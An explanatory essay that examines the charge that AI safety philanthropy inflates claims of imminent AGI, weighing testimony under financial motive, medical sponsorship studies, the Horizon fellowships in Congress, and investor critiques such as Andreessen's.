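# The accusation that AI safety funding sustains exaggerated claims of imminent AGI

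## What the accusation says and how it could be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, which affects predictions of when it will arrive. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that beat humans at most economically valuable work. Campos and Schiff define it as an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the donors and organisations in this area. Such an AI is harder to build and so presumably comes later. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI, or AI of similar effect, will arrive, usually given as a probability, such as an even chance by a certain year. A "short" timeline puts AGI within a few years of when the estimate is made.

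AI safety is research and advocacy that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Much of its money has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or per hour of work. Critics say this money has encouraged alarm, because a few rich donors support organisations and careers that depend on AGI being close. If the critics are right, funding explains a good part of what people say about when AGI will arrive.

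### The donors and the accusers

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Worry about AI is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. According to Campos and Schiff, it spent its first years trying to speed up AGI. It turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, and large philanthropic funding came about a decade later.

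The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its first work on AI safety to 2015 and spreads its grants over more than a dozen causes, including malaria and factory farming. The main donor therefore doesn't need AGI to be near, because it can fund other causes, an option that a grantee working only on AI doesn't have. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded and Elon Musk backed early on, campaigns and makes grants.

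The accusation comes from two camps that have little else in common and disagree about whom the money serves. AI ethics scholars study present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation, and many of them doubt that AGI is near or even a coherent goal. They think talk of imminent AGI benefits the AI companies. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, basically an effective altruist organisation, and warns ahead of its stock market listing that the sale would send billions more into the movement. Technology investors think the same talk helps the case for regulation. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer"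 is a hostile label for people who think AI may kill or disempower humanity.

### Four claims in one

The accusation contains four claims, and people tend to argue for the first and then assume the rest. The funding claim is that AI safety work receives a lot of money from a few donors. The influence claim is that this money changes what people say about AGI timelines, or which people get a hearing. The exaggeration claim is that the resulting timelines are shorter than the evidence warrants. The profit claim is that donors or recipients gain financially from short timelines.

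Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Suppose a handful of donors pay for nearly all AI safety work, but the grantees spend the money on tools for inspecting neural networks and never publicly discuss when AGI might arrive. The funding claim would then be true and the influence claim false. Or suppose that grants move a research community's typical forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2040, when a careful reading of the evidence would have supported 2035. The grants would have influenced the forecast without making it too early. A foundation could also fund work that predicts AGI much too early and gain nothing from it.

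A shareholder in an AI company gains from news that AGI is near even when the news is true, so profiting from a claim doesn't prove that it is exaggerated. Enthusiasts can also predict that AGI will arrive far sooner than it does without anyone paying them.

The accusers have a decent case that funders influenced AI safety in general, as distinct from influencing timelines. Campos and Schiff think it is difficult to overstate the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which let the funder express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. But the people who rose with the new money after 2015 expected AI to improve more gradually than MIRI did, and thought the safety problem was more tractable. This fits the accusation poorly, because the better-funded group held the less alarming views. It settles little about timelines, though, since how gradually AI improves is a different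 question from when AGI arrives.

Accusers also often merge two separate claims, that AI may be catastrophic and that AGI will come early. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 may think it will probably kill everyone, while a company founder who expects it in three years may be looking forward to it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war but gave no date. The heads of the top AI companies signed it, along with hundreds of professors. In Roytburg's account, Sacks complains about warnings of "Godlike" AI and about the public mood, without referring to a date.

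This matters for funding because the incentives differ. A safety organisation can raise money on a distant danger ("start now, the problem will take forty years"), and can perhaps do so for longer. A near date adds urgency, but once it passes, donors can see if the forecast was wrong.

### What a motive does to testimony

In reply to Sacks, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people take the risk seriously "isn't an argument against it." Logicians mostly side with him. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. Her position may still be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's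 *Fallacies* gives a closer parallel, in which industrialists produce studies showing that the pollution from their own factories is within the law. Those studies may still be sound even though they are self-serving.

Klement argues that a belief's bad origin shows it to be false only if the source is anti-reliable, meaning wrong much more often than right, and such sources are rare. A merely unreliable source, like a magic eight-ball, gets yes-or-no questions right half the time, so learning that a belief came from one gives you no evidence against it. An accuser who infers that AGI is far off because donors paid for the forecast has to show something like anti-reliability in funded forecasters, which is a much stronger claim than that they are biased.

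Motives do matter when deciding how far to take someone's word. Most people can't check the technical arguments about AGI and have to rely on experts. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman argues that a novice choosing between two experts, with nothing else to go on, should trust the unbiased one if the other is clearly biased. He weighs testimony by dividing the chance that an expert would make a claim if it were true by the chance that the expert would make it if it were false.

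An example with invented numbers shows how much an expert's financial interest can matter. You start with a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, which is odds of 3 to 7. A disinterested expert says "soon" 80% of the time when that is true and 20% when it is false. The ratio is 4, so on hearing "soon" you multiply the odds by 4 and get 12 to 7, or about 63%. An expert whose salary depends on the answer says "soon" 90% of the time when it is true and 80% when it is false. The ratio is then 1.125, so hearing "soon" raises your estimate only to about 33%.

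If the salary alone determined the expert's answer, so that the expert said "soon" whatever the facts, the ratio would be 1 and you would stay at 30%. A financial motive can make the testimony worthless as evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 30%. You would have a reason only if the expert were more likely to say "soon" when it is false than when it is true, as with Klement's anti-reliable source.

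With the same numbers, the salaried expert says "not soon" 10% of the time when AGI is near and 20% of the time when it isn't, so hearing it lowers your estimate from 30% to about 18%. A statement against the expert's financial interest therefore moves your estimate four or five times as far as a statement that serves it.

It would take twelve of the salaried experts, each judging independently, to provide as much evidence as one disinterested colleague, and the experts may not be independent. Goldman shows that if a second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second's agreement adds no evidence, even if it is sincere. If a hundred grantees took their timelines from the same three essays, their agreement would add roughly nothing to the evidence in those essays.

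Long before this accusation, Goldman also described something very close to it in general terms. He suggested that a whole research community might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders to improve its funding prospects. Novices would have trouble detecting this, and trouble weighing the charge when it came from rival experts outside the field, as it does in this dispute. Investors in AI companies stand to lose from regulation, and ethics scholars compete with safety researchers for attention and grants. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may have biases, and suspects that this is the usual situation. In that situation, a layperson should at least discount both sides' claims for bias.

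### Selection and incentive

If people with safety funding do expect AGI sooner than people without it, the explanation could be a selection effect, in which funders pick people who already hold that view. The view then becomes common among funded people even though nobody changed their mind for money. It could also be an incentive effect, in which people adopt, keep or overstate a view because their income depends on it. Accusers usually mean the incentive effect. The selection effect may be more common, and it can mislead a listener who isn't aware of it just as much.

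Suppose ten honest experts, each as good as the disinterested one above, judge independently. A donor who likes the answer "soon" looks for one who believes it and pays to put that person on stages and front pages. If AGI is near, the donor is practically certain to find someone. If it isn't, the chance is still 89%. So the existence of a sincere, competent, well-funded expert who says "soon" should raise your estimate that AGI is near from 30% to about 32%. That is almost exactly as much as the salaried expert's statement raised it, even though nobody here has shaded an opinion. Asking all ten experts would fix this selection problem, but if funding influences what experts say, asking more funded experts would produce the same tilt again.

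Selection can skew forecasts toward early dates without any donor's involvement. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, compares old predictions and finds AGI researchers about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. AI Impacts thinks the likely reason is that optimists go into the subject, but concedes that AGI researchers might know more. The data are old and thin (13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 by other AI researchers), so they don't justify adding twenty years to a current forecast. Selection also affects who states a prediction. In a thought experiment from AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 mention it, so someone who reads all ten books sees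 only the early dates.

There is also pressure to understate, since many people don't want to sound like cranks and some keep their short timelines private. And if people who come to believe AGI is near tend to move into safety work, those outside it will look sceptical partly because the believers have left. A gap between the funded and the unfunded could then appear without any donor influence.

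### What medicine found about sponsors

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors affect findings, because researchers can sort thousands of trials by funder and compare the outcomes. The standard source is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues of 75 papers on drug and device studies. Its main figures are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 in 100 industry-funded ones would.

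| Outcome, industry-sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

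The harms figure is too imprecise to show a difference. Cochrane rates the evidence on efficacy as moderate-quality and the evidence on conclusions as low-quality. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, and no worse on the other usual methodological checks, so the standard checks don't detect whatever tilts the outcomes.

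Some of the tilt may come from innocent selection. *Treatment Success in Cancer*, a comparison of industry and public trials, attributes the companies' higher success rate to their habit of taking only very promising drugs as far as a randomised trial. That could explain better results, but it can't easily explain the last row of the table, where sponsored authors draw conclusions that fit their own data less well. It also can't easily explain the results of head-to-head trials of statins, the cholesterol drugs. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports that the sponsor's own statin tended to come out ahead, and the rival statins can't all be the best one, though a company may choose to fund the comparisons it expects to win.

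Nonprofit money isn't obviously neutral either, which matters here because the donors in question are foundations. *Randomised trials in context* gives figures from Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl, who looked at 546 drug trials and found favourable outcomes in 85% of those with an industry sponsor, 72% with a nonprofit one and 50% with a government one. Excluding the nonprofit trials that had some industry money lowers the nonprofit figure to 62%, still above the government's. The sponsors may have been testing different kinds of treatment, so the gap only hints that nonprofit funding affects results.

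This mechanism mostly doesn't carry over to forecasts of AGI. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) stresses that drug companies usually do more than provide funding. They and their contractors design most of the trials the companies sponsor, analyse the data, hire ghostwriters and decide what to publish. A foundation that gives a forecaster a grant and reads the result a year later has far less control. Its interest in the result is also less definite. A drug company wants the results to favour its drug, while a foundation that has misjudged a danger is wasting its own money and should, in principle, want to know.

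A mistaken donor may not find out that it is wrong, because philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving itself observes, has poor feedback loops. A company with no profits eventually runs out of money, but a donor can carry on. Forecasts also leave more room for judgment than trials, which sponsors still tilt despite protocols and control groups. A timeline is nearly all interpretation, and a companion Cochrane review of financial conflicts in systematic reviews found the larger effect in interpretation. Authors with a conflict were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.98), while two studies of the results themselves found no difference. The effect on interpretation isn't uniform across medicine, however. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* cites a large meta-analysis by Chiu and colleagues that found no clear link between industry money and spin.

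The medical studies show a much smaller effect than the invented experts do. At a 30% starting chance, the salaried expert says "soon" 83% of the time and the disinterested one 38%, a ratio of about 2.2, compared with 1.27 and 1.34 in the table. An expert with a tilt of roughly the medical size might say "soon" 85% of the time when it is true and 35% when it is false. That expert's word would move you from 30% to 51%, which is a real loss compared with the 63% you would reach with the disinterested expert, but still most of the shift. Whether funded AGI forecasters are more like this expert or the salaried one is an empirical question, but nobody can run the Cochrane comparison on them because there are too few forecasts and hardly any have come due.

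### What would count as evidence

Six observations would help, each bearing on a different part of the accusation.

- Do people without safety money hold the same timelines? If they do, money isn't needed to explain the view. If they don't, the gap could come from incentives, selection or better knowledge. The obvious comparison group is AI researchers at large, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 of them. But the survey comes from AI Impacts, which has taken EA money, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers distrust it for that reason. Their suspicion concerns the framing of its questions on existential risk, so the questions about dates may be safer ground.

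- Did funded people hold their views before the money came? This separates selection from incentive. MIRI's early history counts in favour of selection, since its founder was trying to build AGI fifteen years before Open Philanthropy began its AI work (though MIRI had smaller donors, and believing that AGI is possible isn't the same as expecting it soon). An early conviction clears a person of having sold an opinion. It doesn't clear the donors of having given that person a louder voice than equally able people who disagreed.

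- Do funders pay for contrary work? A donor who wanted only one answer would have little reason to commission the opposite one. The amount matters, and so does what happens next, since a prize for the best criticism is cheap if the winners never get another grant.

- Do funded forecasters lengthen their timelines when the evidence turns? This is the salaried expert saying "not soon", and it deserves more weight than another short forecast from the same person. The evidence does have to have turned. A forecaster who holds still through a year of rapid progress, or shortens after it, has done nothing suspicious.

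- Do their forecasts miss in one direction? Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today becomes one that anybody can check later, as with the prediction of an eclipse. Repeated forecasts that come due too early would support the exaggeration claim, and progress that keeps arriving ahead of forecast would count against it. Single misses say little, since an event with a 30% chance fails to happen most of the time. And to bring money into it, one would have to show that unfunded forecasters miss by less.

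- Do people who change their minds lose funding? This is the most direct test of an incentive effect and the hardest to run. Grants end for many reasons, and a funder rarely has to give one. The cases that matter most may also leave no record, because a researcher who expects to lose a grant over a longer timeline can simply not publish it. Somebody who did publish, and whose income afterwards is a matter of public record, would be worth more here than any number of general statements about incentives.

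## The Washington fellowships of 2023 and the AI ethics scholars' case

The AI ethics scholars argue that the donors paid people to build AGI as well as to warn about it, because the hopes and the fears both start from a belief that a godlike machine is coming. The scholars think this belief has drawn researchers and lawmakers away from the harm that existing systems do, which benefits AI companies. In October 2023, the news outlet Politico added names and sums in an investigation of who was paying AI advisers in Congress.

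### From a donor's belief to a company's gain

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired in November 2022. In her account, people who feared AGI helped fund two of the companies now trying to build it. The first was OpenAI, which Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others founded in 2015, committing $1 billion to building AGI that would benefit humanity. Five years later OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model trained on vast amounts of text, and other companies raced to build larger ones. Gebru co-wrote a paper on the dangers of that race and says Google fired her over it. The second company was Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded and which then raised $704 million, mostly, she writes, from effective altruist billionaires.

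EA grants also paid for recruiting at universities, where student chapters taught classes on AI safety. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards. It listed its sponsor as the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose company had just gone bankrupt. Gebru had never seen that much prize money in any academic discipline. "Research priorities follow the funding," she concludes. That is plausible, though a prize for safety papers rewards work on safety regardless of when the author expects AGI.

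Gebru and Torres broadened the argument in a 2024 paper on the ideas behind the money. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to transcend human limits, and Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their view that the AGI utopia and the AGI apocalypse are two sides of one coin, and that a handful of billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars behind the bundle. These billionaires include Moskovitz and Tallinn, but also Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that slowing AI down will cause deaths. The tens of billions therefore can't be a measure of what donors spend on AI safety.

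Their objection to AGI itself is closer to an engineering argument. Nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so its builders can't show that it is safe. This may be a good reason not to build AGI, but it applies equally whether AGI is three years away or a hundred.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discuss the effect on lawmakers in *The AI Con* (2025). The book opens in late 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, began the eighth of his forums on AI by asking everyone in the room for their p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They contrast it with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because software had matched his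 driver's licence photo to footage of someone else stealing.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, argues that harms like this one lose out because of the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, 2025). To illustrate with invented numbers, a grant that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average if only the 8 billion people alive today are counted. If ten trillion future people are counted as well, it saves about ten million, a benefit that no campaign against wrongful arrests could match.

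Loi and colleagues argue that AI companies benefit from this because the risk of extinction doesn't threaten their profits. The companies keep making money if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if everyone dies. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, adds on its page about *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. But the argument about profits holds only while governments do nothing, since a government that took extinction seriously might restrict the companies.

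### What the argument assumes

Longtermist reasoning is hard to reconcile with the charge that donors need AGI to be close. A donor who believes that a tiny chance of extinction at any date outweighs everything else will fund AI safety even if AGI is a century away, and so has little need to exaggerate.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan denies that people in these movements base their concerns on tiny probabilities in practice. Those who worry about advanced AI generally expect it very soon, and their models put it long before 2100. Brennan therefore thinks the disagreement is about facts, since somebody who believes AI might drive us extinct in 30 years will worry more about AI, while somebody who doesn't will worry more about the climate. If Brennan is right, the scholars need the premise that claims of imminent AGI are exaggerated. Their charge that AGI is a distraction is much stronger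 if AGI is far off, so they can't use that charge as evidence that it is.

The scholars argue separately that claims of imminent AGI are exaggerated, mostly from the nature of the technology. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, Bender and Hanna call the chatbots behind the current wave of hype a parlour trick, in which readers imagine a mind behind fluent text. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, objects that companies present AGI as the next big step for language models with "little proof" of how large a step it would be. A hostile review, *“The AI Con” Con*, replies that Bender and Hanna's picture would have suited the AI of 2020. Bender and Hanna finished the book in late 2024 and models have improved a great deal since, so the parlour trick is now among the weaker parts of their case. Because this argument is about the technology, its strength doesn't depend on who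 funds AI safety.

The scholars also disagree about whose money matters. Gebru's essay is about philanthropists and investors with EA sympathies. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an essay for Scientific American, Bender and Hanna blame "junk science" from corporate labs and from academic groups with heavy industry funding, which "AI doomers" then cite. On that account, the exaggeration starts in the companies and the safety movement passes it on, so ending every EA grant would not remove its source.

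### What Politico found

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* is mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first cohort. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone who works in a congressional office or a federal agency.

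By October 2023 this money was paying more than a dozen AI fellows. Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Critics objected most to the placements in Congress.

| Host of the fellow | Role in AI policy | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
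| Senator Martin Heinrich | One of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI | The senator decides policy, and senior aides supervise the fellow |
| Senator Mike Rounds | One of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI | None |
| Senator Todd Young | One of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI | The fellow works on biosecurity and has little to do with AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Co-author of a plan to license advanced AI | Wouldn't say whether the fellow, who came from OpenAI, was working on licensing |
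| House Science Committee | Key committee for AI rules | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Key committee for AI rules | The fellow worked largely on a law about chips and science, and now has a permanent job there |

Horizon's fellowships were a small part of the spending. CSET received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021, which was nearly all its funding. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. He had been CSET's founding director, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

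In the month of the first RAND grant, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed proposal for licensing AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that the draft wasn't final and that the organisation's rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Politico describes both Alstott and Matheny as well-known effective altruists. Matheny, at least, had run CSET with Open Philanthropy's money before he worked in the Biden White House, so the 2023 grant probably didn't persuade him to share the funder's worries, though it gave more resources to people who already did.

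### The objections and the replies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the network's fixation on speculative harm was almost a caricature of reality. She expected it to distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the leading companies, since few others could afford to comply. Two of those leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial ties to Open Philanthropy or to Moskovitz. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden the companies with vast resources and spare the small ones. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners."

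Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction." He worried that it would crowd out other concerns if Congress dealt with AI only once. RAND's spokesman thought analysts could discuss catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time. Neither offered a measurement, such as the share of hearings or bills devoted to each kind of risk.

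The conflict-of-interest complaint came from people who monitor Congress professionally. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. He and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for technology fellows in Congress. The comparison is a fair answer to the suggestion that Horizon did something unusual, but Stretton's rule would apply to any funder with a stake in the laws its fellows work on.

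Levine also said that Open Philanthropy funds many grantees in AI policy who don't share its concerns about catastrophe. CSET's spokeswoman likewise said that some of its researchers emphasise present harms, and that CSET has complete discretion over its projects and recommendations. Funding people who disagree with the funder would count against the accusation. But these statements come from the organisations under suspicion, and Politico gives no names or amounts, so readers can't check how much of the funding went to such people.

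Critics of the network also had some access to lawmakers. Raji attended one of Schumer's forums, civil rights groups were present when Schumer asked for everyone's p(doom), and several such groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill with Senator Cory Booker in September 2023. Raji complained that the other side had far more money and was "so homogenous in their ideology". The critics are close-knit too. Hanna directs research at Gebru's institute, Bender and Hanna have written papers with Raji, and their podcast grew out of a group chat that included Gebru. Goldman's argument for giving less weight to experts who aren't independent therefore applies to them as well as to the grantees.

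### The 2022 document

Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico that they don't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Politico had found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests" in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. It also promised there to value "ideological diversity" and said it didn't expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation." The wording about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's fellowship page.

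The document is decent evidence of selection by subject. A person can be interested in catastrophic risk and think it small, but most people who build a career on a danger think it's real, so asking for the interest will tend to bring in people with the belief. The document is weaker evidence against the denials, because a programme can ask for an interest without testing anyone's opinions, and Horizon may have selected differently once it became independent. It is no evidence of selection by views on timelines, because someone who expected AGI in 2080, or who cared only about engineered viruses, would have met the description.

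Selection can also happen before anyone reads an application. If two thirds of applicants already worry about catastrophe, a programme that ignores their opinions will still select a cohort in which about two thirds do. An effective altruism job board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks". But Horizon's adverts also reach other audiences. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) is aimed at students and recent graduates interested in AI, biotechnology or technology policy, and doesn't mention catastrophe. A survey of applicants and fellows could show how much each route contributes to the fellows' views.

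### Horizon since the investigation

Horizon has kept growing. Its advert for the 2026 cohort mentions more than 85 other fellows and alumni. PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* repeats Horizon's statement that every alumnus has gone on to graduate study or a job in policy or public service, including at the Senate Commerce Committee and the Government Accountability Office. In 2026 Horizon recruited a 2027 cohort and advertised a part-year programme for people moving into AI policy. The programme offers mid-career professionals financial support and connections, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026).

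Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, but tax filings now give a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from the filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the most, a single grant of $11.8 million, or 39% of the total. The next two largest funders, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them. Both pass on money for other donors, so the couple's true share could be higher. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon declines government and corporate money, which would rule out direct payments from AI companies.

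Supporters and critics agreed in 2023 that the network had grown because Congress lacked staff who understood technology. The shortage persists. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, though one Republican was about to hire a fellow to do so. An office without such staff will probably accept free expertise from whoever offers it, and for several years one couple's fortune funded the most generous offers.

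### Evidence about timelines

The case is strong that the funding influences who gets a hearing. A single funder paid for specialists in the offices of all three senators to whom Schumer had delegated AI, and for nearly all of a think tank whose experts testify to Congress. The funding probably also affected the agenda, though this is harder to trace. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Loi and colleagues point out that Heinrich took a fellow from Open Philanthropy's programme in 2022 and later became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, which they call a direct channel of influence. But a senator who already cared about AI would have been more likely both to want such a fellow and to be given a leading role in that work.

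None of this concerns the date of AGI. The Politico article quotes no fellow, reports no forecast by a fellow or a think tank, and gives no example of anyone who changed a predicted date after a grant. Its critics repeatedly complain that the network cares about "long-term" risk at the expense of the present, which is almost the opposite of objecting to short timelines. The "long-term" label may mislead, because many of the people it describes expect AGI soon. Still, a reader relying only on the article would conclude that Open Philanthropy was paying people in Washington to think about the distant future. Open Philanthropy also granted $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and that statement gave no date either.

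Loi and colleagues criticise surveys that ask AI scientists for the probability of human-level AI by 2030, because the answers are personal judgments about something without precedent. This objection implies that the forecasts are unreliable, but not that they are too early. The nearest date they discuss is Altman's, who by their account claimed that AGI could be achieved in 2025. Altman has a company to promote, so his optimism doesn't need safety funding to explain it. They also quote two writers from within the EA world, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who estimate that AI's effective cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year. This funded claim could be tested for exaggeration, but Loi and colleagues object to its apparent precision without offering an alternative figure. They also suggest that longtermist methods may systematically neglect slow political dangers, such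 as the erosion of democracy, but concede that showing this would take empirical research.

The closest thing to testimony about an incentive effect is a remark by Gebru in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres. She said that a decade earlier, people who feared superintelligent AI were on the fringe, and a researcher didn't have to "buy into it because that's where the money comes from", but that in the last few years they had become impossible to avoid. Gebru has worked in the field throughout and is well placed to notice such pressure, but she names nobody who gave in to it. She was also describing a whole outlook, of which predicted dates for AGI are one part. Later she asked whether Yudkowsky hadn't expected the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses ours, in 2023. Torres replied that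 this was a long time ago and that Yudkowsky's views had shifted in the early 2000s. If Yudkowsky made that forecast, he was wrong, but he made it more than a decade before Open Philanthropy spent anything on AI.

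## The investors' case, from Andreessen's 2023 essay to the dispute of September 2026

Marc Andreessen, one of the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres accuse of promoting AGI, had already written in June 2023 that people who warn about AI do it for pay. He counted AI ethicists among them. David Sacks made the same accusation against effective altruists in 2025. By September 2026 the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism by name, and President Trump was calling the fear of AI a hoax.

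### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen co-founded a16z, the venture capital firm that published his essay on its website. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because he thought a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, borrows the "Baptists and bootleggers" model from economists, who named it after two groups in American Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining society. Bootleggers gained from the ban because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI sincerely expect a catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals.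 He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as an example. Reformers wanted it to break up the largest American banks, but he says it left those banks much larger.

Up to this point, the model does not include philanthropists, and the Baptists may be right. Andreessen then adds that a cynic would suspect some Baptists of being bootleggers too, namely those paid by universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets to attack AI. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger." A few paragraphs later he makes the accusation in his own voice. He groups the "AI safety expert", the "AI ethicist" and the "AI risk researcher" into one profession and writes, "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

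This changes the meaning of "bootlegger." The original bootlegger profits from the rule, and the executives' motive likewise depends on which regulations pass. A salaried researcher profits from the worry and may have less work once a rule has settled the matter, so the researchers' motive, if they have one, is to keep people worried for as long as possible. A temperance lecturer who charges a speaking fee would be a closer comparison.

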